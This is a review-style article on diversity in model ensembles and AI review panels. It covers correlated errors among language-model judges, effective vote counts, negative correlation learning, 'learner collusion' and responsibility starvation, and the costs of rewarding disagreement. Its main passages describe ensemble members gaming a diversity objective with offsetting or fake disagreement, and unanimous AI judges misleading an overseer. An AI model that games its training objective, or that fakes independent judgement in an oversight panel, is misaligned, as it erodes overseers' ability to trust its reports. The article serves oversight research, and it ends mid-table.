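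Nobody has fully explained why models' errors coincide. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the internal activity of 14 models from 8 families and found it more similar on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most solved (0.90 against 0.83, where 1 is the maximum). The pattern reversed in mathematics. Untrained networks scored even higher than trained ones on this measure, so some of the similarity probably comes from network design and is weak evidence of shared misconceptions.

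### How many votes a panel is worth

Correlation can be converted into an effective number of independent votes. For M members with an average error correlation of ρ, the usual formula is

effective votes = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

A panel has as many effective votes as members when ρ is 0, and only one when ρ is 1. For values in between, the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/ρ, however many members join. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so adding similar judges could not raise the panel above about 2.6 effective votes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where small models made rough numerical estimates, thirty answers were worth 1.65 independent answers.

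| Panel | Members | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six strong judges (same source) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 |
| The same six plus five weaker open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |
| Judges from seven families (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Numerical estimates from different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |

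An overseer who only counts votes will therefore trust unanimity too much. When the nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

The effective number of votes is a poor target for someone building an ensemble, though, because it measures how much averaging over the members reduces random variation in their errors and doesn't measure how accurate they are. Adding five weaker models to the six strong judges doubled the effective number, but the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of items, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

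Low correlation between pairs also doesn't rule out errors that the whole panel shares. Imagine four equally common kinds of code change and three reviewers, A, B and C:

| Kind of change | Wrong in the first panel | Wrong in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A only |
| 2 | A and C | B only |
| 3 | B and C | C only |
| 4 | nobody | A, B and C |

In both panels, each reviewer is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as independence would predict, so every pairwise correlation is 0. But the first panel is never unanimously wrong, while the second is unanimously wrong on a quarter of all changes.

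Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it comes from just 17 problems, but no vote or other rule for choosing among the models' answers could have got any of those 17 right.

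Pairing models from different families may therefore reduce shared errors less than the error correlations suggest. Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts about true and false claims from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one method of reading them, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of the two models matters much more than whether they come from different families.

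### Sixteen models on fifteen psychotherapy cases

All these studies need a correct answer to compare with. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that has none, where one would expect different models to offer different perspectives if they do so anywhere. A psychotherapist wrote fifteen short fictional cases without a diagnosis, and sixteen models from ten families explained how they would understand each case. Each model chose from a list of ten therapeutic approaches, such as cognitive-behavioural or psychodynamic, and wrote 600 to 800 words. The researchers ran every case thirty times and analysed 7,082 texts.

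To count distinct readings, they used the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, based on measures of biodiversity. The calculation starts from a table of similarities between every pair of items, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Dividing the table by the number of items and taking its eigenvalues gives a set of shares λ that add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

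Vendi Score = exp(−sum of λ log λ)

Suppose two of three code reviews are identical and the third has nothing in common with them. The shares are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the entropy is 0.64, and the score is 1.89, so the three reviews count as slightly fewer than two. If all three were completely different, the score would be 3. If every pair had a similarity of 0.9, the shares would be 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03, and the score would be 1.34.

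Sixteen reviews with that same pairwise similarity would score about 1.76, so comparing groups of equal size is safest. The score also depends on the similarity measure. Vega-Barbas and colleagues used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts about the same case in the same format are likely to get similar lists.

On average, the sixteen models produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct readings, compared with 1.43 for sixteen texts from a single model. The single model's runs listed the ten approaches in different orders, which added variation to its texts. The true gap is therefore probably larger than 0.26, but it is still small for fifteen extra models.

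The study also identified which model differed most from the others. In an earlier exercise with three models and the same cases, GPT-4o was the outlier in 67% of runs. In the panel of sixteen, it was the outlier in only 20%, behind two models that had not been in the smaller panel. If a review tool labels one model "the dissenting model", that label depends as much on the rest of the panel as on the dissenter.

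Disagreement also did not rise on the cases that the psychotherapist had written to allow several readings. It was 1.68 on those cases, against 1.70 on cases meant to be read within a shared framework that does not work well. Disagreement varied more with the subject, from 1.63 for trauma to 1.77 for depression. The cases may not have differed as intended, since nobody independently checked how many readings each one allowed. Even so, it would be unwise to treat low disagreement as proof that a question has only one reasonable answer.

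### Different models or different questions

A team can also get variety from one model by asking it several versions of the question. "Is this change safe?" might mean "Could an attacker exploit it?" or "Will it break anything for existing users?", and a careful reviewer could answer yes to one and no to the other. This is a mild form of enforcement, because the questions differ but the model can still give the same answer to each.

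Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, compared the two sources of variety on three sets of yes/no questions. They had one model write three interpretations of each question, then took a majority vote either across one model's answers to the three interpretations or across three models' answers to the same interpretation. Among the GPT models, voting across interpretations scored on average 1.4 percentage points below its best member, and voting across models scored 3.7 points below. Among the LLaMA models, voting across interpretations scored 11.1 points above its best member, and voting across models scored 10.5 points below.

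Rosales and Miret conclude that interpretations are the better source of diversity, but their results support this only weakly. On two of the three sets, GPT-4 did better when asked the original question directly than any GPT vote of either kind. On the third, a single rewording already reached 99.1%, so voting could barely improve the result.

The large gain for LLaMA is also doubtful. On one set, a LLaMA model was right on 9%, 7% and 8% of the questions under the three interpretations, yet the vote scored 54%. An ordinary vote can only be right when at least one of the three answers is right, so it could not have exceeded 24%, the sum of the three scores. The scoring must have treated answers differently for the vote than for the individual interpretations, perhaps when a reply contained no clear yes or no.

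Different interpretations can still be useful to an overseer, because they reveal that a question is ambiguous, which a mixed panel may hide. Rosales and Miret judged a third of a sample from one of their question sets to be ambiguous. When a model's answer changes with the interpretation, someone may need to clarify the question before anyone can tell whether the answer is wrong. But if the model doesn't know about a vulnerability, asking in three ways is unlikely to make it find it.

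### Why builders turn to enforcement

*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian AI research organisation Gradient Institute, argues that builders must deliberately design for diversity by varying the underlying models, their training and their prompts. The evidence on developers and model families suggests that varying the models alone often leaves much of the shared error, which is a good reason to look for a stronger method.

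A method that enforces diversity would need to reduce the invisible error, and more disagreement doesn't prove that it has. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded ensemble members for disagreeing, DIV rose, but mostly because the members got worse.

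## Rewarding diversity in training, and how members fake it

In the late 1990s, Yong Liu and Xin Yao introduced negative correlation learning, a well-known method that trains an ensemble of neural networks with a loss that rewards disagreement. Rosen had trained networks one after another in 1996, penalising each for errors that correlated with those of earlier networks. Liu and Yao trained all the networks together and pushed each one's output away from the ensemble's average output.

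### Negative correlation learning

Reeve and Brown (2018) set out the rule in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*. For each training example, the method corrects member i's prediction by subtracting a small multiple of

(f_i − t) − β(f_i − f̄)

The first part pulls the prediction towards the correct answer t, and the second pushes it away from the ensemble's average f̄. The diversity weight β sets the strength of the push.

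Suppose the answer is 10 and two members predict 14 and 10. With β = 0, the first member gets a correction proportional to its own error of 4, and the second gets none because it is already right. With β = 1, both get a correction proportional to 2, the error of their average, so training moves the second member away from the correct answer to compensate for the first.

The original derivation of this rule was inconsistent. Liu and Yao treated the average as a constant at one step and then relied on a fact that holds only if it varies. Brown and colleagues showed that the resulting rule nevertheless follows the gradient of a sensible loss:

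average member loss − β × DIV

The definition of DIV gives two other ways to write this:

(1 − β) × average member loss + β × pooled loss

pooled loss + (1 − β) × DIV

The first version shows that β = 0 trains each member independently and β = 1 trains the pooled prediction directly. The second shows that for any β below 1, the loss still penalises diversity that leaves the pooled prediction unchanged. Raising β only shrinks this penalty until it reaches zero at β = 1, and above 1 the loss rewards such diversity.

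### A shift that costs nothing

If the two members from the earlier example, which both predict 11 when the answer is 10, engage in learner collusion, one shifts up by s and the other down by s. Their losses become (1 + s)² and (1 − s)², which average 1 + s². DIV is s², and the pooled prediction is still 11, with a loss of 1. The training loss is therefore 1 + (1 − β)s².

| Shift s | Average member loss | DIV | Pooled loss | Training loss, β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 |
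|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 101 | 100 | 1 | 11 | 1 | −9 |

At β = 1, two members that both predict 11 have the same training loss as two that predict 21 and 1, and neither pair has any information that the other lacks. At β = 1.1, the pair that predicts 21 and 1 has the lower loss, and moving its predictions further apart around the same average would lower the loss without limit.

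The table also suggests why trouble might appear suddenly as β approaches 1. If noise in training pushes the members apart with a constant force, the penalty stops them at a distance proportional to 1/(1 − β). This distance is five times as large at β = 0.9 as at 0.5, and ten times as large at 0.99 as at 0.9.

Jeffares and colleagues offer a related explanation that applies to squared loss. They prove that training with a weight β is equivalent to training each member towards a target that overcorrects for the ensemble's error. If the pooled prediction is 11 and the correct answer is 10, the target is 9 at β = 0.75 and 1 at β = 0.99.

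### Why the weight should not exceed 1

Brown and colleagues derived a looser upper limit on β of M/(M − 1) for an ensemble of M members, which is 2 for a pair and 1.25 for five members. This limit seems to contradict the table because it comes from changing one network's weights while everything else stays fixed.

Suppose only the first member in the example moves, so that the predictions are 11 + s and 11. The average member loss is then 1 + s + s²/2 and DIV is s²/4, so the training loss is 1 + s + (1/2 − β/4)s². This curves upwards whenever β is below 2, the threshold given by the formula M/(M − 1). At β = 1.5, the training loss therefore eventually rises if one member moves alone, but if both members move equally in opposite directions, it is 1 − 0.5s², which keeps falling as they move further apart.

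Brown and colleagues called their limit conservative because they had checked only part of the loss's curvature, so training could fail before β reached it. In their experiments, error usually fell as β increased, then rose steeply once the networks' internal weights grew out of control. This mostly happened no earlier than β = 1, but they could not prove that 1 was the true limit. Reeve and Brown report that a later proof settled this for negative correlation learning by showing that the weights diverge for any β above 1.

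Jeffares and colleagues extended the result to essentially any loss that can grow without bound, including cross-entropy. Suppose a code change is unsafe and two reviewers both report a risk of 0.9. Because they agree, their training loss is 0.11 whatever β is. If the second reviewer instead reports one in a million, its own loss is 13.8, but the two reports average 0.45, which gives a pooled loss of only 0.80. At β = 1.2, the training loss for this pair is about −0.43, so minimizing it favors this pair over the one that was right. The pooled risk of 0.45 is below the cutoff of 0.5, so the unsafe change passes.

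### Pooled training on photographs

The algebra shows that β = 1 permits collusion, but not that collusion happens or does harm. One could reasonably expect pooled training to work best, since people will use the pooled prediction. Jeffares and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained eight kinds of ensemble from scratch, once with the members trained independently and once with them trained together on the loss of their averaged probabilities, and measured the accuracy of the pooled prediction each time.

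| Member network | Members | Independent training (β = 0) | Pooled training (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (half width) | 10 | 61.00% | 53.41% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (full width) | 5 | 68.56% | 61.96% |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |
| MobileNet V3 (small) | 5 | 67.43% | 57.34% |
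| MobileViT | 3 | 61.29% | 54.69% |

Independent training did better every time, by 4 to 14 percentage points. The researchers tuned the learning rate and similar settings for every model, so a single bad setting is unlikely to explain the gap.

The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, in tests that used ensembles of five ResNets and raised β in steps of 0.2. Accuracy was worst at β = 1, and the individual members were poor there too. Using ten members or averaging the scores before converting them to probabilities did not help. A different type of network also did badly on photographs of house numbers.

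Pooled training also produced a larger generalization gap, the difference between test loss and training loss. On both CIFAR sets, the gap kept growing under pooled training but levelled off much lower under independent training. The jointly trained ensembles also learned more slowly on the training data. Their diversity rose early, and the members' own errors fell only later. This order fits the idea that spreading predictions apart is easier than making them accurate.

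### Three signs of collusion

To look for collusion itself, Jeffares and colleagues turned to regression, where the members predict numbers. They trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four tabular datasets and raised β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with ten runs each. Diversity on the test data stayed fairly low for most values of β, then rose sharply near 1. It was often far larger than the squared error of the pooled prediction, so the members were much further from each other than their average was from the truth.

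They then measured how much of this diversity came from constant offsets. They calculated how far each member's predictions were above or below the ensemble's on average, and subtracted that amount from all of that member's predictions. This leaves the pooled prediction unchanged. If an ensemble has two members, and one always predicts 3 above the average and the other 3 below, the correction reduces DIV from 9 to 0.

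Correcting for constant offsets typically removed about half the diversity at β = 1. That half would be useless to an overseer, because a reviewer whose risk estimates are always 0.3 above the group's raises the same objection to every change, safe or unsafe. The other half could be real disagreement or collusion in which the members switch directions from one input to the next, which the correction would not detect.

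The last sign was that the members depended on each other. If one member's error cancels another's, removing either should make the ensemble worse. In the earlier example with a shift of 3, the members predict 14 and 8, and the pair has a loss of 1. Dropping one at random leaves a loss of 16 or 4, which averages 10. Jeffares and colleagues randomly dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the members from their trained ensembles, 100 times for each model. Test error rose sharply for ensembles trained with weights near 1 and hardly changed for those trained with lower weights.

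An overseer who reads the members' reports individually has much the same problem as someone who uses one member without the rest of the ensemble. Each report may look like an independent opinion but be a number that makes sense only when averaged with the others.

Checking pooled accuracy can miss the problem. On one of the four datasets, a set of Facebook posts, diversity rose as it did on the others, but the pooled error barely changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that nearly all the useful information was in one input variable, so the ensemble had no real diversity to lose.

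The offset and dropped-member tests covered only regression. For photographs, the evidence for collusion is less direct and consists mainly of the early rise in diversity, the weak members and the larger generalization gap. Other mechanisms could produce the same results, and later research has proposed some.

### Other explanations for the failure

An ensemble trained on its pooled prediction is in effect one large model, and large models can overfit by learning the noise in their training data. Reeve and Brown studied this using degrees of freedom, a measure of how strongly a model's predictions respond to the answers it trains on. For networks in which only the last layer learns, they proved that the degrees of freedom grow at an increasing rate as β rises. They also proved that whenever the training answers contain noise, some β below 1 gives a lower expected error than β = 1.

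Overfitting could account for much of the generalization gap without any collusion. On six regression datasets, test error usually fell at first as β increased and then rose sharply near 1, while training error kept falling. But overfitting does not obviously explain the constant offsets, so both overfitting and collusion may have occurred in the experiments of Jeffares and colleagues.

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) challenge the collusion account more directly in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*. They decoded speech from magnetic recordings of brain activity, which are so noisy that researchers combine many recordings of the same sound. They passed each recording through the same network, averaged the scores, and trained on the loss of that average. This beat every other method in six of seven settings. With 100 recordings per speech sound, its balanced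 accuracy was 64%, compared with 57% when they averaged the brain signals first and 11% when they trained on single recordings and averaged the predictions afterwards.

They point out that when collusion increases diversity without changing the pooled loss, it raises the members' average loss by the same amount. This is correct, as the table of shifts shows. Pooled training therefore doesn't reward collusion, but it does nothing to prevent it.

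Their success probably depends on having one network instead of several. Every recording goes through the same weights, so there are no separate members, with one always scoring high and another always scoring low. The predictions for single recordings still became more extreme. For speech sounds, the network gave its top choice an average probability of 66%, compared with 8% under ordinary training, and these probabilities were less well calibrated. The averaged predictions were good, but the individual ones exaggerated both confidence and disagreement.

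Another recent check found no sign of collusion. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) compared training that adjusts members through the pooled prediction with training that treats the pooled prediction as fixed. On one measure of molecular energy, the ensemble's error was 0.0190 with the first method and 0.0191 with the second. The members' average error was only slightly higher, at 0.0196 and 0.0197, so they had little diversity of any kind. Because the training aims for consensus, this is a weak test of whether members will collude to disagree.

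### Language models that stop learning

The most detailed alternative explanation comes from language models. In *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of eight LoRA versions of one base model on multiple-choice questions. They used the same family of losses as Jeffares and colleagues, although they number the weight in the opposite direction, so their 0.1 is 0.9 on the scale used here. For the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the losses on the training data were as follows:

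| β | Average member loss | Pooled loss | DIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.133 | 0.084 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.061 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 0.99 | 0.384 | 0.157 | 0.227 |
| 1 (pooled) | 4.366 | 0.261 | 4.105 |

Pooled training gave the worst pooled loss, even on the training examples. Overfitting cannot explain this, because an overfitted model does well on its training data. Lin and colleagues conclude that training got stuck, and they call the cause responsibility starvation.

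When an ensemble averages probabilities and trains on cross-entropy, each member's correction is weighted by its share of the total probability the members gave to the right answer. Suppose the three code reviewers report risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for an unsafe change. Their shares are 8%, 17% and 75%, so the correction to the reviewer that was most wrong gets the smallest weight. If that reviewer had reported 0.001, its weight would be below 0.1%, and it would learn almost nothing from the mistake. Independent training gives each reviewer a weight of one third.

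A member can therefore give the same answer to every question, as long as another member covers the questions it gets wrong. After pooled training, three of eight versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model each chose a single option letter for every question of HellaSwag, a test about how a described scene continues. Each of the eight had a worse loss than uniform guessing, although their pooled prediction was good.

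A code reviewer stuck in this way might call every change unsafe, which is manufactured disagreement. The ensemble's pooled accuracy might fall too little to reveal the problem. Qwen's ensemble answered 88.0% of the test questions correctly after pooled training, compared with 89.6% at β = 0.9, even though its members' average loss on the training data was about seventy times higher after pooled training.

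Starvation and collusion both arise because the pooled loss constrains the members' combined output but barely constrains how they divide the work. They are still different failures, and starvation cannot explain everything that Jeffares and colleagues saw. Pooled training also did badly with squared loss and when the ensemble averaged scores. In both cases, every member gets the same correction regardless of its own prediction, so none can starve in this way.

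### Weights just below 1

Giving some weight to the members' own losses prevents starvation, because no member's weight on a correction can fall below (1 − β)/M. At β = 0.9, the stuck reviewer in a group of three would have a weight of at least 3.3%. Lin and colleagues switched the Llama ensemble to β = 0.9 after one pass through the data with pooled training. Within about twenty training steps, the large differences between its members' losses had mostly disappeared.

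Ensembles that trained at β = 0.9 from the start also did better on new questions. The Llama ensemble's accuracy rose from 78.3% to 85.6%, and its pooled loss fell from 0.61 to 0.43. Doubling the number of members to sixteen raised the loss under pooled training to 0.96 but lowered it slightly at β = 0.9. The right weight depended on the base model. The two most capable models came within a percentage point of independent training's accuracy already at β = 0.99, whereas the weakest did not at any weight above 0. Lin and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences between weights mean little.

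Other groups have also found that intermediate weights avoid the collapse. Jeffares and colleagues usually saw collusion only close to β = 1, and ensembles of simple convolutional networks had their lowest test loss at weights between 0 and 1. In one experiment, Brown and colleagues used twelve small networks to predict a chemical property of drug compounds, and negative correlation learning at a weight equivalent to about 0.92 cut the squared error from 0.77 to 0.59. The gains were largest for big ensembles of very simple networks and shrank as the networks became more complex. Two older methods that vary the training data predicted house prices significantly better than negative correlation learning did.

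Attempts to keep β at 1 and block collusion by other means have been less successful. Jeffares and colleagues randomly left some members out of each training step, so that a member's partner would not always be present to cancel its errors. Diversity fell as they had hoped, but each member trained on less data and became weaker, and the ensemble did not improve.

In 2026, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues proposed a different compromise, which raises each member's probability to a power below 1 before averaging. When Lin and colleagues tested this on the Llama ensemble, its accuracy was about the same as at β = 0.9.

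Preventing collapse is a weak argument for a diversity weight, since independent training does that too. A stronger one is that the weight can sometimes lead members to learn different rules. Lin and colleagues show this with an artificial problem in which each input is a point on a square and the answer is yes or no. The answer is always yes in the lower-right quarter, always no in the upper-left quarter, and a coin flip in the other two. Each member is a simple classifier that can draw only one straight boundary. No single member fits the data, but a pair does if one separates left from right and the other separates top from bottom. The two then agree where the answer is certain and disagree exactly where it is a coin flip, which is what an overseer would want.

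With eight members and a diversity weight of β = 1, 14 of 24 training runs got stuck in a poor arrangement, and 9 were still stuck after five times as much training. At β = 0.99, all 24 quickly found the right arrangement. Below roughly β = 0.75, the members settled on nearly the same compromise and stopped disagreeing. The diversity reward therefore produced informative disagreement within a range of weights, with failures above and below it.

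The range exists because no single member can fit the data. According to the formula that Lin and colleagues derived for its lower end, that end moves closer to 1 the better one rule fits, and the range disappears if one rule fits perfectly. This is the case in the archive of code changes, where the presence of tests predicted every verdict. Three reviewers that all rely on tests already have almost no training loss, and a member that learned the cue about user input would give the same answers on every example in the archive. A diversity reward calculated on those examples therefore doesn't push the reviewers toward that cue, whatever the value of β.

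## What enforced diversity costs when members are already accurate

When one rule already fits the training data, the members make few training errors for a diversity reward to correct. The reward still applies to every training example, including those that all members already answer correctly and confidently. On those examples, members can differ only if at least one becomes less confident in the correct answer or gets it wrong.

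### No room above certainty

Suppose two image classifiers each give "cat" a probability of 0.98 for a photograph of a cat. Neither probability can rise by more than 0.02. If one rose to 1.00 and the other fell to 0.96, the average would stay the same, but the classifiers would still agree in practice. For them to disagree substantially, one probability would have to fall much further than the other could rise, which would lower the average.

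The table compares this pair with a pair that starts out unsure, using cross-entropy and plain averaging.

| Probabilities that the two members give the right class | Average member loss | DIV | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.98 and 0.50 | 0.357 | 0.056 | 0.301 |
| 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| 0.60 and 0.20 | 1.060 | 0.144 | 0.916 |
| 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.714 | 0.116 | 0.598 |

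When one member of the confident pair drops to 0.50, DIV rises by only 0.056, while the average member loss rises by about 0.34 and the pooled loss becomes fifteen times as high. By contrast, the members of the unsure pair can move apart by equal amounts without changing the pooled loss, as in learner collusion. If one of them instead learns something that takes it from 0.40 to 0.80 while the other gets slightly worse, the pooled loss falls.

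If every member gives the right class a probability of 1, the pooled loss is 0 and cannot go lower. The decomposition alone then implies that adding diversity raises the average member loss by at least the amount of diversity added.

The damage is smaller in a larger ensemble. If three members stay at 0.98 and a fourth falls to 0.50, the average is 0.86, so the ensemble still answers "cat", but with less confidence. Members can also disagree about the wrong classes without lowering the probability of "cat", for instance if one gives the remaining 0.02 to "dog" and another gives it to "fox". But this difference is too small to alert an overseer, and disagreement of this kind is impossible among code reviewers that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", because there is only one wrong answer.

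### Small networks and large ones

Experiments are needed to find out how often enforced diversity does more harm than good. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles, usually of four networks each, to classify photographs from four datasets. Some ensembles consisted of small networks, such as ResNet-8, and others of large ones, such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet. The researchers rewarded diversity during training in some runs, penalised it in others, and did neither in the ordinary ensembles used for comparison.

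They tried four diversity terms. One was DIV itself, calculated with plain averaging, and another was the variance of the members' probabilities for the right class. The other two used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart probability distributions are and so also counts disagreement about the wrong classes. One compared each member with the average of the rest, and the other compared all the members at once.

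Rewarding diversity improved accuracy in 73% of 86 small-network ensembles but lowered it in 61% of 134 large-network ensembles. Another 29% of the large-network ensembles showed no significant change. An ensemble counted as better or worse only if its accuracy differed from that of ordinary ensembles by more than two standard errors.

| Diversity term | Small networks: helped | Small networks: hurt | Large networks: helped | Large networks: hurt |
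|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIV | 17 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 3 of 34 | 23 of 34 |
| Variance | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Each member against the rest | 10 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 1 of 31 | 18 of 31 |
| All members at once | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 34 | 17 of 34 |

(The last column adds up to 83, one more than in the paper's overall tally.)

For small networks, rewarding variance helped every time, while rewarding each member's distance from the rest hurt about as often as it helped. For large networks, each of the four diversity terms hurt at least half of the ensembles.

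These percentages depend on the weights that Abe and colleagues tried, and a study that used only weak rewards would probably have found less harm. They also kept the same training settings for every weight, so better tuning might remove some of the harm, though tuning did not fix the ensembles of Jeffares and colleagues at β = 1.

The results on ImageNet show how the harm grows with the weight. Abe and colleagues call the weight γ, and in their formula for the DIV term it equals −β, so negative values of γ encourage diversity. (Their general formula for the other three terms has the opposite sign, which contradicts their own description of it.) On the β scale, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks had these accuracies:

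| β | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| −0.1 (diversity penalised) | 71.37% |
| 0 (independent training) | 71.49% |
| 0.5 | 71.10% |
| 0.9 | 70.16% |

The loss at β = 0.9 is 1.3 percentage points, far less than the drop Jeffares and colleagues saw at β = 1 with the same type of network. Abe and colleagues could not do enough runs on ImageNet to estimate the noise, so the gap between 71.49% and 71.37% may be due to chance.

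Rewarding diversity in the large-network ensembles lowered their accuracy and made their probabilities less reliable. It worsened both their cross-entropy and their calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Accuracy also fell on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs that differ somewhat from the training data.

Abe and colleagues found a similar transition outside image recognition when they trained networks of four sizes on tabular data about forest cover. The diversity reward made the largest networks worse at every strength and the smallest ones better. The second-largest networks improved with a mild reward but got worse with a stronger one.

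Penalising diversity had roughly the reverse effect. It lowered accuracy in 56% of small-network ensembles, while about three quarters of large-network ensembles did as well as before or better. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty may reduce the members' variance, much as using larger networks would, but they did not test this.

### Where the added disagreement falls

A diversity reward would be worthwhile if it made members disagree mainly where they would otherwise have been wrong. To check whether it did, Abe and colleagues used a measure they call counterfactual accuracy. They calculated the DIV of an ensemble trained with a diversity reward on each test image, then looked up how often an ordinary ensemble, trained without the reward, had classified the same image correctly.

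Abe and colleagues found that the stronger the diversity reward, the larger the share of high-disagreement images that an ordinary ensemble would have got right. This share, the counterfactual accuracy, would be low if the reward separated the members only on errors. An ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images on which members newly disagreed.

They argue that this is to be expected. To make members disagree only on their future mistakes, a training method would have to identify those mistakes in advance, which would make it a perfect error detector. The training labels reveal some mistakes, but a large network makes very few on its training data.

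Disagreement can still be a useful warning when counterfactual accuracy is high. Suppose an ordinary ensemble is right on 950 of 1,000 answers, and a second ensemble, trained with a reward, splits on 20 of the 50 wrong answers and 48 of the 950 right ones. About 71% of the splits fall on right answers, yet the second ensemble is still about eight times as likely to split where the ordinary ensemble is wrong as where it is right. The more worrying result is that the share of splits falling on right answers grew with the reward, so the disagreement the reward added must have been less selective than the disagreement already there.

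The same trend appeared in small networks and in random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees deliberately built to differ from each other. Misdirected disagreement alone therefore cannot explain why the reward helped small networks and hurt large ones. Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how much harm each misdirected disagreement does. Small networks give fewer answers that are both confident and right, so more of their answers have room to improve.

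Large networks often make confident predictions that are already correct. An ordinary ensemble of ResNet-50 networks made about 55% of its ImageNet predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct. If a diversity reward applies equally to all predictions, much of its effect will fall on these confident ones, which it can barely improve.

### Two tests of the explanation

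If the ceiling on probabilities causes the harm, removing it should prevent the harm. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large networks with squared loss, which allows outputs of any size, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Of 16 such ensembles trained with a diversity reward, 12 did better than independently trained ones.

This supports the explanation, but only indirectly for tasks with numerical outputs, because the networks were still classifying photographs. It also doesn't show that high weights are safe, since members without a ceiling can still collude.

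The other test lowered the members' confidence through label smoothing, which trains a model to give the right class slightly less than full probability. Abe and colleagues used a smoothing strength of 0.1, which with ten classes sets the target for the right class at 0.91. Smoothing reduced the harm from strong rewards, but accuracy still fell as diversity rose.

The second result is harder to interpret. A target of 0.91 leaves members only a little more room than a target of 1, so we would expect only a small improvement even if the ceiling were the whole cause. A stronger version of the test might settle this. Abe and colleagues also note that they did not separate the effect of network size from the effects of accuracy and confidence. If confidence is the cause, a large model on a very hard problem might benefit from a diversity reward, as small networks did. In that case, someone building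 a review panel should check how often its members are confidently right on the actual task before deciding whether to reward diversity.

### Varied members or stronger ones

An ensemble can be diverse without making any member less accurate if it combines networks of different designs that perform about equally well. To test whether this helps, Abe and colleagues used a pool of 304 independently trained networks to form 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each with four networks of similar performance. They compared these with ensembles of four networks of the same design.

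When the average member loss was the same, the mixed ensembles usually had a slightly lower pooled loss. But the ensembles with the lowest pooled loss overall had the strongest members, which hardly disagreed with each other. This was also true on images that differed from the training data, including artificially corrupted ones.

Abe and colleagues describe this as an opportunity cost. Choosing four networks because they differ may mean passing over four better networks that agree, though the diversity itself does no damage. They recommend encouraging diversity in weak models, where their best random forest was also the most diverse. When they made ResNets gradually wider, the ensembles kept improving. Diversity rose at first, but beyond a certain width it fell, and the improvement came entirely from better members. Disagreement between language models also shrinks as the models get larger.

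The advice to pick the strongest members is about the accuracy of the pooled answer. A panel chosen this way would make fewer mistakes, but its members would probably raise few objections to those that remained. Whether an overseer should accept this depends on what other checks could catch the remaining mistakes.

### A language model rewarded for leaving its parent

Text usually has several plausible continuations, so a language model's predictions are rarely as close to certain as a good image classifier's. A diversity reward should therefore have more room to make language models disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether such a reward could restore the disagreement that models lose when they share their early training.

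They copied each of their small character-level models 62.5% of the way through training. The original, called the parent, continued ordinary training. The copy, called the branch, saw the remaining text in a different order, and its loss rewarded predictions that differed from the parent's current ones. The reward's weight works like β, but it applies only to the branch, and the pooling is geometric.

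The table gives results for the smallest model, which has 2.76 million parameters, on text that was not in its training data. The unit is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

| Pair of models | Average member loss | DIV | Pooled loss (geometric) | Pooled loss (plain average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
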